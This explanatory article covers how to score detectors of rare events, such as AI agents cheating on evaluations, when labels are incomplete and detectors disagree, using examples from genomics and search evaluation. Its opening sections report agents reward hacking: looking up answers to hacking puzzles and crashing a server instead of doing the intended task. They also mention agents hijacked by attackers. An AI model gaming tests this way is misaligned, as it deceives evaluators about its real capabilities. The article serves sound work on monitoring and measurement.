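# Evaluating rare-event detectors when ground truth is incomplete and the detectors disagree

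## Why is it hard to score a detector of something rare?

A rare-event detector searches a large collection for rare cases, such as intrusions in a computer's logs, early tumours among thousands of scans, or fraudulent payments among honest ones. Scoring a detector means comparing its output with labels that record which items are true cases. This is routine when the cases are common, but when they are rare, some familiar summary statistics become much less informative, and finding all the true cases takes more work than most evaluators can do. Many evaluators therefore run several imperfect detectors side by side and get sets of flags that only partly overlap.

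Tests of AI agents have recently made the problem pressing. An agent is a language model that works on a task by itself, running commands and reading the results in a loop. Each test produces a transcript of what the agent wrote, ran and saw. Some agents cheat on these tests. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how its designers implemented it. They searched the logs of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and found agents that looked up the answers to hacking puzzles on the web. Other agents crashed a server with junk traffic when the task asked them to exploit a specific flaw. This is an example of reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of success on a task without doing the intended task.

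How rare cheating is depends on whether one counts only successes or all attempts. Hamin and Edelman give lower bounds for successful cheating of 0.1% to 0.3% of logs, depending on the type, on two public benchmarks, and 4.8% on an internal one. Attempts are more common. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts any action outside a task's scope or rules, whether or not it works. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the institute's rates for five models, which range from 7.8% to 14.1% of runs.

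### The basic measures

A *unit* is one item that a detector judges, which here is one transcript. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) points out that a signal can appear in a single message, in a whole transcript or in a pattern across many transcripts. If an agent tries the same forbidden download ten times in one transcript, counting by message gives ten cases instead of one.

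The *event* is the rare thing being detected, here cheating, and each unit either contains it or does not. *Prevalence* is the share of all units that contain it. A *detector* is anything that flags units: a keyword search, a trained classifier, a person, or a large language model with a prompt. A language model used this way is called an *LLM judge*, or a *scanner* when it searches agent transcripts.

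*Recall*, called sensitivity in medicine, is the share of true events that a detector flags. *Specificity* is the share of event-free units that it does not flag, and one minus specificity is the false-positive rate. *Precision* is the share of its flags that are true events. Recall depends only on the events and specificity only on the event-free units, but precision depends on both.

To compute any of these, an evaluator scores the detector against *reference labels*, which may or may not be correct. Ground truth is *incomplete* when the reference labels omit some true events or leave some units unchecked.

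### Three detectors and 10,000 transcripts

Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 transcripts, and 100 of them contain cheating. The evaluator does not know how many contain cheating or which ones do. Three detectors search the transcripts for cheating.

| Detector | Recall | Specificity | True events flagged | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.98 | 80 | 198 | 29% | 97.8% |
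| B | 0.60 | 0.99 | 60 | 99 | 38% | 98.6% |
| C | 0.50 | 0.99 | 50 | 99 | 34% | 98.5% |

Detector A finds 80 of the 100 events. It also wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 event-free transcripts, which makes 198 false alarms, so its precision is 80 out of 278, or 29%. B's precision is 60 out of 159, or 38%. These are not bad detectors, but even with a specificity of 98%, most of the transcripts A flags contain no event.

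Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is nearly useless here. A detector that flags nothing classifies 9,900 transcripts correctly, which gives it a score of 99.0% and puts it ahead of all three detectors. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) also warns that a classifier can reach 99% accuracy without finding a single event. Accuracy also ranks B above A, because B's 99 fewer false alarms outweigh the 20 extra events that A catches. F1, a popular average of precision and recall, ranks B above A too, at 0.46 against 0.42. On a test set with as many events as non-events, both measures would put A first, even though the detectors themselves would be the same.

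Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, object to accuracy, precision and F1 for these reasons when the aim is to choose an LLM judge. They recommend balanced accuracy, the mean of recall and specificity, or equivalently Youden's J, which is recall plus specificity minus one. A scores 0.78 on J and B scores 0.59. Their argument is a good one for comparing how often two AI models misbehave. The share of transcripts that a detector flags equals its false-positive rate plus J times the prevalence. If the detector has the same error rates on both models, subtracting one model's flag rate from the other's cancels the false-positive rate and leaves the true difference in prevalence multiplied by J.

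For the person who has to read the flags, the problem is false alarms. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on software that helps doctors spot early cancer in the oesophagus, cautions that even balanced accuracy can make a detector look better than it is, because a modest false-positive rate still produces a prohibitive number of false alarms when nearly every patient is healthy. Detector A has a balanced accuracy of 0.89, but it raises about five false alarms for every two real cases it flags.

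### Why precision moves with prevalence

Write *p* for prevalence. Then:

precision = (*p* × recall) / (*p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × false-positive rate)

As *p* shrinks, so does the first term, but the second barely changes. The results below keep recall and specificity fixed and vary only how common cheating is.

| Prevalence | Precision of A | Precision of B | Precision of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
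| 10% | 82% | 87% | 85% |
| 1% | 29% | 38% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 6% | 5% |

On a test set that is half positives, three detectors would have the same near-perfect precision. But at a prevalence near the lowest of the CAISI figures, about one flag in twenty would be correct.

Axelsson (1999) showed this for computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. His example was a small installation that produces a million log records a day, of which about 20 belong to real intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusive record needs a false-positive rate of around 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At 1 in 1,000, precision falls to about 2%, and he thought nobody would bother to respond to the alarms. He concluded that the false-alarm rate limits such a system far more than the detection rate does. Detector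 A is also limited mainly by its false alarms. Perfect recall would raise its precision only from 29% to 34%, whereas halving its false alarms would raise it to 45%.

The same arithmetic applies to detectors of hijacked AI agents, meaning agents that an attacker has turned against their user's wishes. One detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) has an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it scores a random attacked run above a random clean one about 88% of the time. But when 2% of runs are attacked and the threshold is set to catch 80% of attacks, its precision is 0.076, or roughly twelve false alerts for each true one.

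The table above assumes that recall and specificity stay constant as prevalence changes. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises treating them as stable for practical purposes, which is a fair first approximation because neither formula contains the prevalence. But populations in which an event is common often differ in other ways from those in which it is rare. According to *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, a review of 23 meta-analyses of medical tests found a significant link between prevalence and recall or specificity in about one in three, with specificity falling by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage point of added prevalence. Specificity also depends on which event-free units it is measured on. In the hijacking study, three detectors flagged difficult clean runs more often than plainly benign ones, so their precision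 depended on the mix of clean runs about as much as on how rare attacks were.

### What the evaluator can see

To compare A and B, the example assumes *conditional independence*, meaning that once we know whether a unit contains the event, one detector's verdict tells us nothing more about another's. Real detectors often violate this assumption. If it holds, A and B both catch 48 of the 100 events (0.80 × 0.60 × 100) and both wrongly flag about 2 of the 9,900 event-free transcripts (0.02 × 0.01 × 9,900). The remaining counts follow by subtraction.

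| | True events | Event-free | All units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Only A flags | 32 | 196 | 228 |
| Only B flags | 12 | 97 | 109 |
| Neither flags | 8 | 9,605 | 9,613 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Before anyone checks a transcript, the evaluator sees only the right-hand column, which gives the number of flags and their overlap but no measure of quality.

Suppose people then check all 387 units that A or B flagged, and make no mistakes. These units are the *pool*, which contains every unit flagged by at least one of the detectors used to build the reference labels. Carefully checking a unit to settle its label is called *adjudication*. The evaluator can now fill in the first three rows. They know of 92 events, the exact precision of both detectors, and that A caught 80 events and B caught 60.

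To learn how many events the bottom row contains, somebody has to read transcripts that no detector flagged. The number of hidden events hardly affects specificity. With 8 hidden events, A's false-positive rate is 198 out of 9,900, or 2.00%; with 50, it would be 198 out of 9,858, or 2.01%. But A's recall would fall from 80% with 8 hidden events to 56% with 50. Rarity therefore makes specificity easy to estimate and recall hard. Finding the 8 hidden events would mean reading about 1,200 transcripts for each one, on average, and the amount of reading grows as events get rarer. Robles, Zaidouni and colleagues, in *Threshold Optimization in Multiple Binary Classifiers for Extreme Rare Events*, note that at one event per ten thousand units, people would have to label a million units to find 100 events.

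### Four ways for ground truth to be incomplete

Labels can be incomplete because evaluators checked only the flagged cases, but there are at least three other causes. These causes distort scores differently, so it matters which one an evaluator is dealing with.

**Only some positives are known.** The evaluator has a list of confirmed events, and every other unit is unlabelled. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, staff estimated how much an LLM monitor missed by testing it against cheating examples that people had identified by hand, and presented the resulting counts as lower bounds. *On Evaluation of Outlier Rankings and Outlier Scores*, by Schubert, Wojdanowski and colleagues, describes the same problem in outlier detection. A dataset can contain genuine outliers that nobody has found yet, or that labellers thought uninteresting, and the usual scoring penalises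 a method for finding them. In machine learning, the matching problem is called positive-unlabelled learning, which treats prevalence as an explicit part of the problem, as *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) notes.

**Only flagged units were checked.** This is the situation in the worked example after the pool has been adjudicated. Unlike a bare list of events, the data include confirmed negatives, but only among units that some detector flagged. Robles and colleagues had this problem with data from Google, where human raters saw only what a classifier had scored highly. CAISI used human review to validate every successful cheat it reported, but noted that it could have missed others. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on AI research tasks, a model audited 46 runs, and manual review confirmed cheating in every run it had flagged. The model's flags therefore had perfect precision,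 but its recall could still have been almost anything.

Dubois and colleagues therefore advise also sampling the cases a detector does not flag. In their example, they used keywords such as "sorry" and "dangerous" to search transcripts for agents that had refused a task, and got a few hits. When they read transcripts by hand, they found clear refusals that contained none of the obvious words.

**The labels contain errors.** This can happen even when every unit has a label. Dubois and colleagues distinguish objective features, which one careful annotator can settle, from subjective ones, on which human raters will often disagree. Whether a tool call succeeded is objective, but cheating can be either kind. CAISI admits in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that one of its prompts forbade agents to look up "any additional information" about a vulnerability, although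 its staff thought it reasonable to download the source code. A reviewer who applied that rule literally would have marked legitimate runs as cheating. Such errors matter more when events are rare. In the worked example, reviewers who mislabelled 1% of the event-free transcripts would add 99 false events to the 100 real ones.

**The known positives were planted.** An evaluator who cannot find enough events can create some. ResearchGym altered real runs to produce six with subtle or obvious cheating, and used them to tune the inspecting model's prompt. Planted events have certain labels, but they may not resemble the ways agents cheat of their own accord, and they don't show how many natural events went unnoticed in the unaltered runs.

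One project can combine several of these conditions. ResearchGym planted events to tune its inspector and then checked only the flags.

### What disagreement tells

When labels are incomplete, the pattern of the detectors' verdicts is often the easiest evidence to obtain. In the worked example, A and B disagree about 337 transcripts, which include 44 of the 100 events. When both flag a transcript, it is a true event 96% of the time. The figure is 14% when only A flags it, 11% when only B does, and less than 0.1% when neither does. Reading a disputed transcript is therefore far more likely to reveal an event than reading one that neither detector flagged. CAISI used disagreements to improve its transcript review tool, collecting the cases on which its reviewing models differed and rewriting the unclear rules that those cases exposed. The finished version, described in CAISI's *Using transcript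 review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), averages the confidence scores of three models and reports detections with a mean of at least 5 out of 10. Averaging is convenient but hides how much the models disagree, since scores of 10, 5 and 1 have the same mean as 5, 5 and 6.

Disagreement between two detectors does not show which one is right. The 228 transcripts that only A flagged could contain cheating that B missed, or they could be false alarms that B avoided. Here they are mostly false alarms. Across all 337 disagreements, the detector that raised no flag is right 293 times. Yet A also finds more of the cheating than B does, even though it raises more of these false alarms.

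## Should a case count when any detector flags it, when most do, or only when all do?

When detectors disagree, an evaluator still needs a single list of cases. The simplest way to get one is to count votes and accept a unit if at least *m* of the *n* detectors flagged it. If *m* is 1, a single flag is enough. If *m* equals *n*, every detector must flag the unit. Majority voting lies in between. Before counting votes, though, the evaluator has to determine whether flags from different detectors refer to the same event.

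### When do two reports describe the same event?

In the worked example, each detector gives one verdict per transcript, so matching is automatic but crude. One scanner might flag a transcript because the agent opened the answer file and another because of a harmless web search fifty messages later, and both would count as votes for cheating.

Many detectors report a location, such as a range of messages, a box around a car in a video frame or a stretch of a genome. Two detectors rarely report exactly the same location, so the evaluator has to choose a tolerance. Suppose detectors A and B each report four suspicious passages in one long transcript. A's passages start at messages 10, 40, 70 and 100, and B's start at 10, 43, 78 and 130. The evaluator treats two passages as the same event if their starting points are within the tolerance, and pairs each passage with at most one other.

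| Tolerance (messages) | Matched pairs | Distinct events | Share of events that both report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7 | 14% |
| 5 | 2 | 6 | 33% |
| 10 | 3 | 5 | 60% |
| 30 | 4 | 4 | 100% |

Agreement rises from 14% to 100% although neither detector changed. At a tolerance of 30, some passages also have more than one possible match. A's passage at message 40 is close enough to match B's at 10 as well as B's at 43. If the evaluator merges all reports connected by a chain of matches, all eight become a single event running from message 10 to message 130.

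One-to-many matches also distort precision. Suppose B reports one long episode of cheating as three short flags. If all three may match the episode, B's precision on it is 100%. If only one may match, the other two count as false alarms and precision falls to 33%. Either convention is defensible if every detector is scored the same way and recall counts events rather than flags.

Geneticists have long had to decide whether different detectors have flagged the same case when they look for structural variants, which are changes affecting at least 50 base pairs (letters) of DNA, such as a deleted or inverted stretch. Programs known as callers are used to infer these changes from short fragments of sequenced DNA, and their results often differ on where a change begins and ends. In *Truvari*, English, Menon and colleagues (2022) describe a tool that by default matches two calls only if they are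 of the same type, within 500 base pairs of each other, and at least 70% similar in size and sequence. It pairs the best matches first and uses each call only once unless users allow multiple matches. They warn that lenient matching inflates benchmark scores and merges distinct events, while strict matching does the reverse. When they pooled variants from 36 people, their tool left 41% fewer variants than exact matching did, and the most permissive tool left 77% fewer.

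The choice of matching tool can change which detector ranks first. Maden, Baysan and Aydın (2026), in *Structural Variant benchmarking frameworks*, scored identical sets of calls with three matching tools. On one reference genome, the caller Manta got an F1 of 0.37, 0.17 or 0.42 depending on the tool. Another caller, Wham, had 18 correct calls under one tool and 1,062 under another. Manta ranked first under two of the tools, and the caller GRIDSS ranked first under the third. Maden and colleagues conclude that the field has no accepted definition of when two variants are equivalent.

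A fixed tolerance also treats small and large events alike, so *Benchmark for simple and complex genome inversions* uses a tolerance of 1,000 base pairs for inversions of up to 10,000 base pairs, and 100,000 base pairs for inversions longer than 100,000 base pairs.

Votes are hard to count when matches form a chain. Cameron, Di Stefano and Papenfuss (2019), in *Comprehensive evaluation and characterisation of short read general-purpose structural variant calling software*, matched two calls if both ends lay within 200 base pairs and the sizes differed by at most 25%. Under such a rule, the first call can match the second and the second the third, while the first and third do not match. That could be one event with three votes or two events with two votes each. Cameron and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping every call that overlapped calls from enough other callers, marking each one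 right or wrong, and dividing the totals by the number of callers in the ensemble.

### Voting in the worked example

With whole transcripts as units, the three rules give very different lists.

| Rule | True events | False alarms | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of three | 96 | 391 | 96% | 20% | 0.33 |
| Two of three | 70 | 5 | 70% | 93% | 0.80 |
| All three | 24 | 0.02 | 24% | nearly 100% | 0.39 |

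The any-of-three rule misses an event only if all three detectors miss it, which happens 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 4% of the time. All three catch it 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 24% of the time. Exactly two catch it 46% of the time, so the majority rule has a recall of 24% + 46% = 70%. The same calculation gives each rule's false-alarm rate if you use the detectors' false-positive rates instead of their recalls.

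The majority rule finds 70 cheating transcripts, while A alone finds 80. It loses 16 that only A flagged and gains 6 that A missed but B and C both flagged. But false alarms drop from 198 to 5, because two detectors whose mistakes are rare and unrelated seldom wrongly flag the same transcript. This drop depends entirely on conditional independence. The majority rule's precision also depends on prevalence, and would be only 59% with 10 cheating transcripts instead of 100.

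### What misses and false alarms cost

F1 favours the majority rule here, but it doesn't measure how bad each kind of mistake is. A better way to choose is to loosen the rule one vote at a time and compare the events and false alarms that each step adds. Going from three votes to two adds 46 events and about 5 false alarms, which almost anyone would accept. Going from two votes to one adds 26 events and 386 false alarms, or about 15 false alarms for each extra event. Between these two rules, the evaluator should accept single votes only if missing an event is at least 15 times as bad as raising a false alarm.

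How much a false alarm matters depends on how the flags are used. If a person spends ten minutes reading each flagged transcript, the majority rule requires about 12 hours of reading and the any-of-three rule requires 81. Each of the 26 extra events takes about two and a half hours to find, which could be worthwhile if the cheating would invalidate a published result. If nobody reads the flagged transcripts and the evaluator reports the share flagged as the cheating rate, the any-of-three rule gives 4.9% when the true rate is 1%. The majority rule gives 0.75% and the unanimous rule 0.24%.

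In genetics, either missed mutations or false calls can matter more, depending on the situation. Trevarton, Chang and Symmans (2023), in *Simple combination of multiple somatic variant callers to increase accuracy*, note that clinicians may care most about misses when a biopsy contains little tumour. Cameron and colleagues say that avoiding false calls may matter more when searching for a mutation that a drug could target.

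The value of a lone flag also depends on which detector raised it. Cases flagged only by A include about 12 false alarms per event, compared with 16 for B and 24 for C. An evaluator who would tolerate 20 false alarms to catch one more event should accept lone flags from A and B and ignore those from C. This is equivalent to dropping C and accepting anything that A or B flags.

Some rules require one particular detector to flag the case. To label training data for a mutation caller, *VariantMedium* accepted a mutation if the caller Mutect2 and at least one of two others reported it. Its developers chose this combination because its precision was above 99% on variants they had checked by deeper sequencing. They removed candidates that some caller had flagged but the rule had not accepted, instead of labelling them as negatives. In the worked example, a similar rule that requires A and either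 B or C finds 64 events with 4 false alarms. This rule is only slightly stricter than a majority vote.

Evaluators can also keep every detection and use the number of detectors that flagged it as a measure of confidence. Zhou, Dulloor and colleagues (2018), in *EDF*, combined three programs that draw boxes around vehicles in video. They paired two boxes only if each was the other's closest match and the shared area was at least 70% of the total area the two covered. They scored the results by mean average precision, which depends on both which boxes a detector reports and how well it ranks them by confidence. On driving footage, keeping every box scored 0.401, below the best single program at 0.422. Requiring two programs to agree scored 0.436. Keeping every box but raising the confidence of those with three votes and lowering it for those with one scored 0.451. The order was the same on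 surveillance footage. An evaluator who can work from a ranked list therefore has little reason to discard a lone detection, since it may still be right.

### A lenient first stage and a strict second one

An evaluator can also run the detectors in sequence, with the second examining only what the first flags. If A goes first, the final list contains the 48 events and 2 false alarms that both flag, the same list that requiring both votes would give. Reversing the order doesn't change the list. With A first, B examines only 278 transcripts instead of 10,000, which matters if B is a person or a large model that is expensive to run.

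Final recall can never exceed that of the first stage, so the first stage should be lenient. Suppose the any-of-three rule passes its 487 transcripts to a careful reader who confirms 95% of real events and rejects 99% of false alarms. The final list has 91 events and 4 false alarms, compared with 70 and 5 under the majority rule. But the 99% may be too high, because at least one detector has already flagged every false alarm the reader sees, and these may well be harder to dismiss than ordinary transcripts. If the reader rejects only 90% of them, 39 false alarms remain and precision falls from 96% to 70%. The evaluator therefore needs to measure the reader's accuracy on transcripts that the first stage has flagged.

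Trevarton and colleagues built a test set from a breast tumour in two stages. They first inspected randomly chosen places in the sequenced DNA and found 19 that contained a mutation acquired by the tumour and 1,145 that contained no variant. They then inspected a sample of places that had enough supporting data and where at least two callers had reported a variant. Of these, 108 contained a mutation and 142 did not. The share of mutations rose from under 2% to 43%, which made the inspection far more productive. But the second sample excluded mutations that only one caller had found, so it cannot be used to estimate how many of those exist.

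### How voting has fared in genomics

Voting has its weakest record on structural variants. In *Comprehensive evaluation of structural variation detection algorithms for whole genome sequencing*, Kosugi, Momozawa and colleagues (2019) examined 69 algorithms and found that none could detect every type of variant with both high precision and high recall. This is the usual argument for combining them. In the same year, Cameron and colleagues tested the idea by running ten callers on three datasets from human cell lines that had reference lists, then scoring every combination of callers at every voting threshold.

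Some ensembles beat the best single caller on one dataset, but none did so consistently across all three. Every ensemble that beat it on any dataset included Manta or GRIDSS, which already performed well on their own. On one dataset, requiring three callers to agree would also have let through many false calls. For four of the ten callers, the false calls they shared with at least two others outnumbered their true calls.

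The worked example assumes that the detectors err independently, which makes it very unlikely that many event-free transcripts would fool all three. If 50 did, the precision of the unanimous rule would fall from nearly 100% to 32%. Cameron and colleagues suggest that combining callers brings limited gains when they all use the same evidence, and that new signals would help more than extra votes. They still credit ensembles with protecting against a caller that fails on a particular dataset. Pindel, for instance, had very low precision on one of their datasets but did well on another.

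Results are better for somatic variants, which are mutations that cells acquire during life, including those in tumours. Callers usually find them by comparing a tumour's DNA with healthy DNA from the same patient. Most of this work covers single-letter changes and short insertions or deletions (indels).

Trevarton and colleagues ran seven callers on a melanoma cell line that had a reference list of mutations. For single-letter changes, they recommend accepting a mutation when all but one of the callers report it, because most combinations of callers had their highest F1 at that threshold. Of the single-letter changes on the list, 87.8% were found by all six callers that handled them, so requiring five of the six to agree missed very few. Only 25.4% of the indels were found by all four indel callers. For indels, they recommend using only two callers and requiring both to agree.

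They also measured how quickly false alarms fall as more callers are required to agree. They ran five callers on healthy DNA from ten samples and counted the reported variants whose frequencies did not fit an inherited variant. The totals across the ten samples follow.

| Minimum votes out of five | False calls in ten samples |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,149 |
| 2 | 202 |
| 3 | 40 |
| 4 | 9 |
| 5 | 1 |

With real callers, each extra vote removed roughly four-fifths or more of the remaining false alarms. In the worked example, the second vote alone removes almost 99% of them, so the real callers repeated each other's mistakes far more often than the detectors in the example do.

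*A benchmarking study of individual somatic variant callers and voting-based ensembles* (Guille, Adélaïde and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these tests. It compared 20 callers on four datasets covering the protein-coding part of the genome. It excluded two commercial callers and three based on deep learning from the voting, then tried every combination of the remaining 15 at every threshold, which gave 53,235 settings for single-letter changes and 5,110 for indels.

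| Method | Mean F1, single-letter changes | Mean F1, indels |
|---|---|---|
| Best single caller | 0.890 | 0.831 |
| Best ensemble | 0.927 (3 votes of 6) | 0.867 (2 votes of 4) |
| Recommended three-caller ensemble | 0.926 (2 votes of 3) | 0.858 (2 votes of 3) |

Three callers did almost as well as six on single-letter changes and took about three hours of computing instead of ten. Guille and colleagues prefer a threshold near the majority and argue against demanding all but one vote. With three callers the two rules are identical, since both require two votes. They differ in larger groups, where the stricter rule helps only if nearly every detector finds nearly every event. The worked example is far from meeting that condition, and perhaps many searches for unusual behaviour are too. *Comparative Evaluation of Mutect2, Strelka2, and FreeBayes for Somatic SNV Detection* cautions that requiring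 every caller to agree is likely to miss real mutations when their lists overlap little.

The gain of nearly four points is probably somewhat overstated, because Guille and colleagues chose the winning ensemble from 53,235 candidates using the same datasets on which they scored it. An ensemble from an earlier study is a fairer test. Compared with the best single caller, it scored barely higher on single-letter changes (0.897) and lower on indels (0.804). Guille and colleagues also tested their own ensembles on another sample, where the six-caller ensemble beat the best single caller by 2.7% and the indel ensemble won by 10.2%. But that sample came from the same cell line as one of the original four datasets, sequenced at another centre, and its reference list has only 50 indels. The advantage looks real, but its size on a new tumour is uncertain.

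The conflict with the structural-variant study arises partly because the teams defined success differently. Cameron and colleagues wanted one ensemble that would perform best on every dataset, whereas Guille and colleagues ranked ensembles by their average. In both studies, the best combination differed between datasets. Guille and colleagues also had several good callers to combine. For single-letter changes, at least six of their 13 voting callers had mean F1 scores above 0.80, including Muse at 0.890 and Mutect2 at 0.879. Among the structural-variant callers, two were consistently strong and several were much weaker, and a weak caller's vote counts as much as a strong one's. Single-letter changes also have an exact position, which removes most of the matching problem.

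Looser voting can still be right for structural variants. Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Comparisons of performances of structural variants detection algorithms*, compared accepting any caller's report with requiring at least two callers to agree, using groups of three and five callers. Accepting any report beat the individual open-source callers and roughly matched a commercial one, and going from three callers to five brought no improvement. They used a loose matching rule that counted a call as correct if it was of the right type and started within 500 base pairs of a real variant. They calculated false positives by subtracting the number of matched real variants from the number of calls. As written, that formula lets one call that matches two real variants cancel out a false alarm elsewhere.

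Even so, the result is plausible, because structural-variant callers often miss far more real variants than they report false ones. In one of the tests by Maden and colleagues, Manta had a precision of 90% and a recall of 23%. Pooling the findings of detectors like that can recover missed variants without adding too many false ones. A, B and C are more prone to false flags than to misses, and pooling their findings adds more false flags.

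## What goes wrong when a benchmark lists only some of the events?

The genomics studies could rank callers and voting rules because each study had a reference list of mutations to score them against. Most searches for rare events have no such list, or have an incomplete one. An evaluator who knows how an incomplete list was compiled can often predict how the missing events distort the scores, and can sometimes correct for them.

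### Checking only the flagged units

In the worked example, people adjudicated the 387 transcripts in the pool of detectors A and B and found 92 of the 100 events. If the evaluator treats the other 9,613 transcripts as event-free, A's measured recall is 80 out of 92, or 87%, instead of 80%, and B's is 65% instead of 60%. Both detectors missed every event outside the pool, so leaving those events out can only raise their measured recall.

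Suppose a new detector, D, flags 50 transcripts. Cheating occurs in 40 of them, but 4 of those 40 are outside the pool. The evaluator counts those 4 as false alarms, so D's precision appears to be 72% (36 of 50) instead of 80%. Detector C, which also did not contribute to the pool, loses about three points of precision in the same way.

| Detector | Contributed to the pool | True recall | Measured recall | True precision | Measured precision |
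|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 80% | 87% | 29% | 29% |
| B | Yes | 60% | 65% | 38% | 38% |
| C | No | 50% | 50% | 34% | 31% |
| D | No | 40% | 39% | 80% | 72% |

C's measured recall is correct because C catches half of the pooled events and half of the hidden ones. But A's measured lead over C is 37 points, when its true lead is 30. The error is far larger for a detector designed to catch what the others miss. If it flagged 10 transcripts, including all 8 hidden events, its true precision would be 80% and its measured precision would be 0%.

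Missing labels also distort the scores of ranked lists. Schubert and colleagues give the example of a dataset with 100 objects and 2 known outliers. A method that ranks the known outliers third and fourth gets a precision of zero for its top two, even if its top two objects are genuine outliers that nobody has labelled.

The evaluator can remedy this by checking whatever the new detector flags outside the pool. For D, that means checking at most 14 transcripts. The number of known events then rises to 96, and A's recall falls to 83% even though A has not changed. The evaluator therefore has to recompute every old score whenever the pool grows. If nobody has time to check D's extra flags, the evaluator can report a range for its precision. With 36 flags confirmed and 14 unchecked, that range is 72% to 100%.

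The evaluator can also estimate how much a pool would understate the precision of a detector that didn't contribute to it. This means rebuilding the pool without one contributor and rescoring that contributor, which takes no new checking. B's precision would have appeared to be 30% instead of 38% if A alone had supplied the pool, and A's would have appeared to be 17% instead of 29% if B alone had supplied it. With only two contributors, this test exaggerates the problem because removing one removes a large part of the pool.

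### What happened in information retrieval

Search engine researchers have used pools for decades. In the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of comparative tests, research groups submit ranked lists of documents for each search topic. People judge the top documents from many of these lists, and the organisers treat all other documents as irrelevant. Relevant documents are the rare events here. In the eighth TREC, an average topic had about 95 known relevant documents among 528,000, or roughly one in 5,600.

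Zobel (1998) found in *How Reliable are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?* that TREC overestimated recall and had probably missed many relevant documents. But its measurements of the systems' relative performance appeared reliable.

Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, tested how many relevance judgments an evaluator could lose before the rankings changed. They used three TREC collections, each with 73 to 124 submitted runs, and randomly deleted judgments to leave 90%, then 80%, and eventually 1%. They deleted judgments of relevant and irrelevant documents in the same proportion. After each deletion they ranked the runs again and compared the new ranking with the original using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones. They treated rankings with a τ above 0.9 as equivalent.

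The usual scores fell steadily as judgments were deleted. One of them, mean average precision, averages the precision at the position of each relevant document. It treats unjudged documents as irrelevant, so when a relevant document loses its judgment, retrieving it counts as an error. With enough deletions, the order of the systems also changed.

Buckley and Voorhees proposed a measure called bpref, which ignores unjudged documents. With *R* known events:

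bpref = (1/*R*) × the sum, over the known events, of (1 − *n*/*R*)

Here *n* is the number of units judged event-free that the detector ranks above that event, counting at most the first *R* of them. Suppose a detector ranks an unjudged transcript first, a known event second, a transcript judged event-free third and the only other known event fourth. Average precision is 0.50, but would be 0.83 if the unjudged transcript were not in the list. Bpref is 0.75 in both cases.

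Rankings by bpref kept a τ above 0.9 until half the judgments were removed in the noisiest collection, and until three-quarters were removed in the eighth TREC. The bpref scores themselves were less reliable. *Estimating average precision with incomplete and imperfect judgments* reports that bpref approximates average precision when the judgments are complete but drifts away from it when they are not, and proposes three replacements that still approximate it when judgments are missing.

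These results are encouraging, but random deletion is a mild kind of incompleteness because it doesn't favour any system, whereas a real pool favours the systems that contributed to it. Buckley and Voorhees said that bpref is valid if a retrieved document's chance of being in the pool doesn't depend on whether it is relevant, and that a novel system might violate this condition. The worked example violates it badly, because the pool of A and B contains 92% of the events but only 3% of the event-free transcripts. D's ten false alarms therefore probably all lie outside the pool, and an evaluator who ignored unjudged transcripts would give D a precision of 36 out of 36, or 100%. Treating unjudged transcripts as event-free gives 72%, much closer to the true 80%.

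In *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation With Incomplete and Biased Judgements*, Buttcher, Clarke and colleagues instead tried to fill the gaps by automatically building an unbiased set of judgments from the biased ones. Language models can now do this kind of labelling cheaply. But a model that labels the unjudged units is one more imperfect detector, and any detector that makes the same mistakes will score too well against its labels. Buckley and Voorhees had already warned that earlier methods for doing without human judgments rated good systems much lower than human judgments did.

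### Checking some units more often than others

Medical researchers usually check some of the people who test negative, but a larger share of those who test positive. This creates *partial-verification bias*. Suppose people check all 278 transcripts that A flagged and a random tenth of the 9,722 that it did not. The unflagged transcripts contain 20 events, so the sample should contain about 2. If A is scored on only the checked transcripts, its recall appears to be 80 out of 82, or 98%, instead of 80%. Its specificity appears to be 83% instead of 98%, because the sample leaves out most of the transcripts that A correctly left unflagged.

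Alonzo (2014), in *Verification Bias*, describes the standard correction, which Begg and Greenes published in 1983. The evaluator calculates how often the event occurs among the checked units, separately for flagged and unflagged ones, and applies those rates to all the units:

recall = (event rate among checked flags × number flagged) / (the same product + event rate among checked non-flags × number not flagged)

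For A, the first product is 80 and the second is 2/972 × 9,722, or about 20. Recall is therefore 80 out of 100, which is correct. Precision needs no correction, because the evaluator calculates it from flagged transcripts alone.

The correction depends heavily on a few events. About one time in eight, a random tenth of the unflagged transcripts would contain none of the 20 missed events, and A's estimated recall would be 100%. About as often, the sample would contain four or more, and the estimate would be 67% or lower. The correction also needs an event rate for the unflagged transcripts, so it can't be used if people checked only the flagged ones.

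It also assumes that the decision to check a unit depends only on the detector's verdict. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* warns that doctors may refer patients for other reasons, which makes the measured rates unrepresentative. Similarly, if reviewers chose their 972 unflagged transcripts from agents with suspiciously high scores, they might find 10 events instead of 2. The formula would then give an estimate of 100 missed events for A and a recall of 44%.

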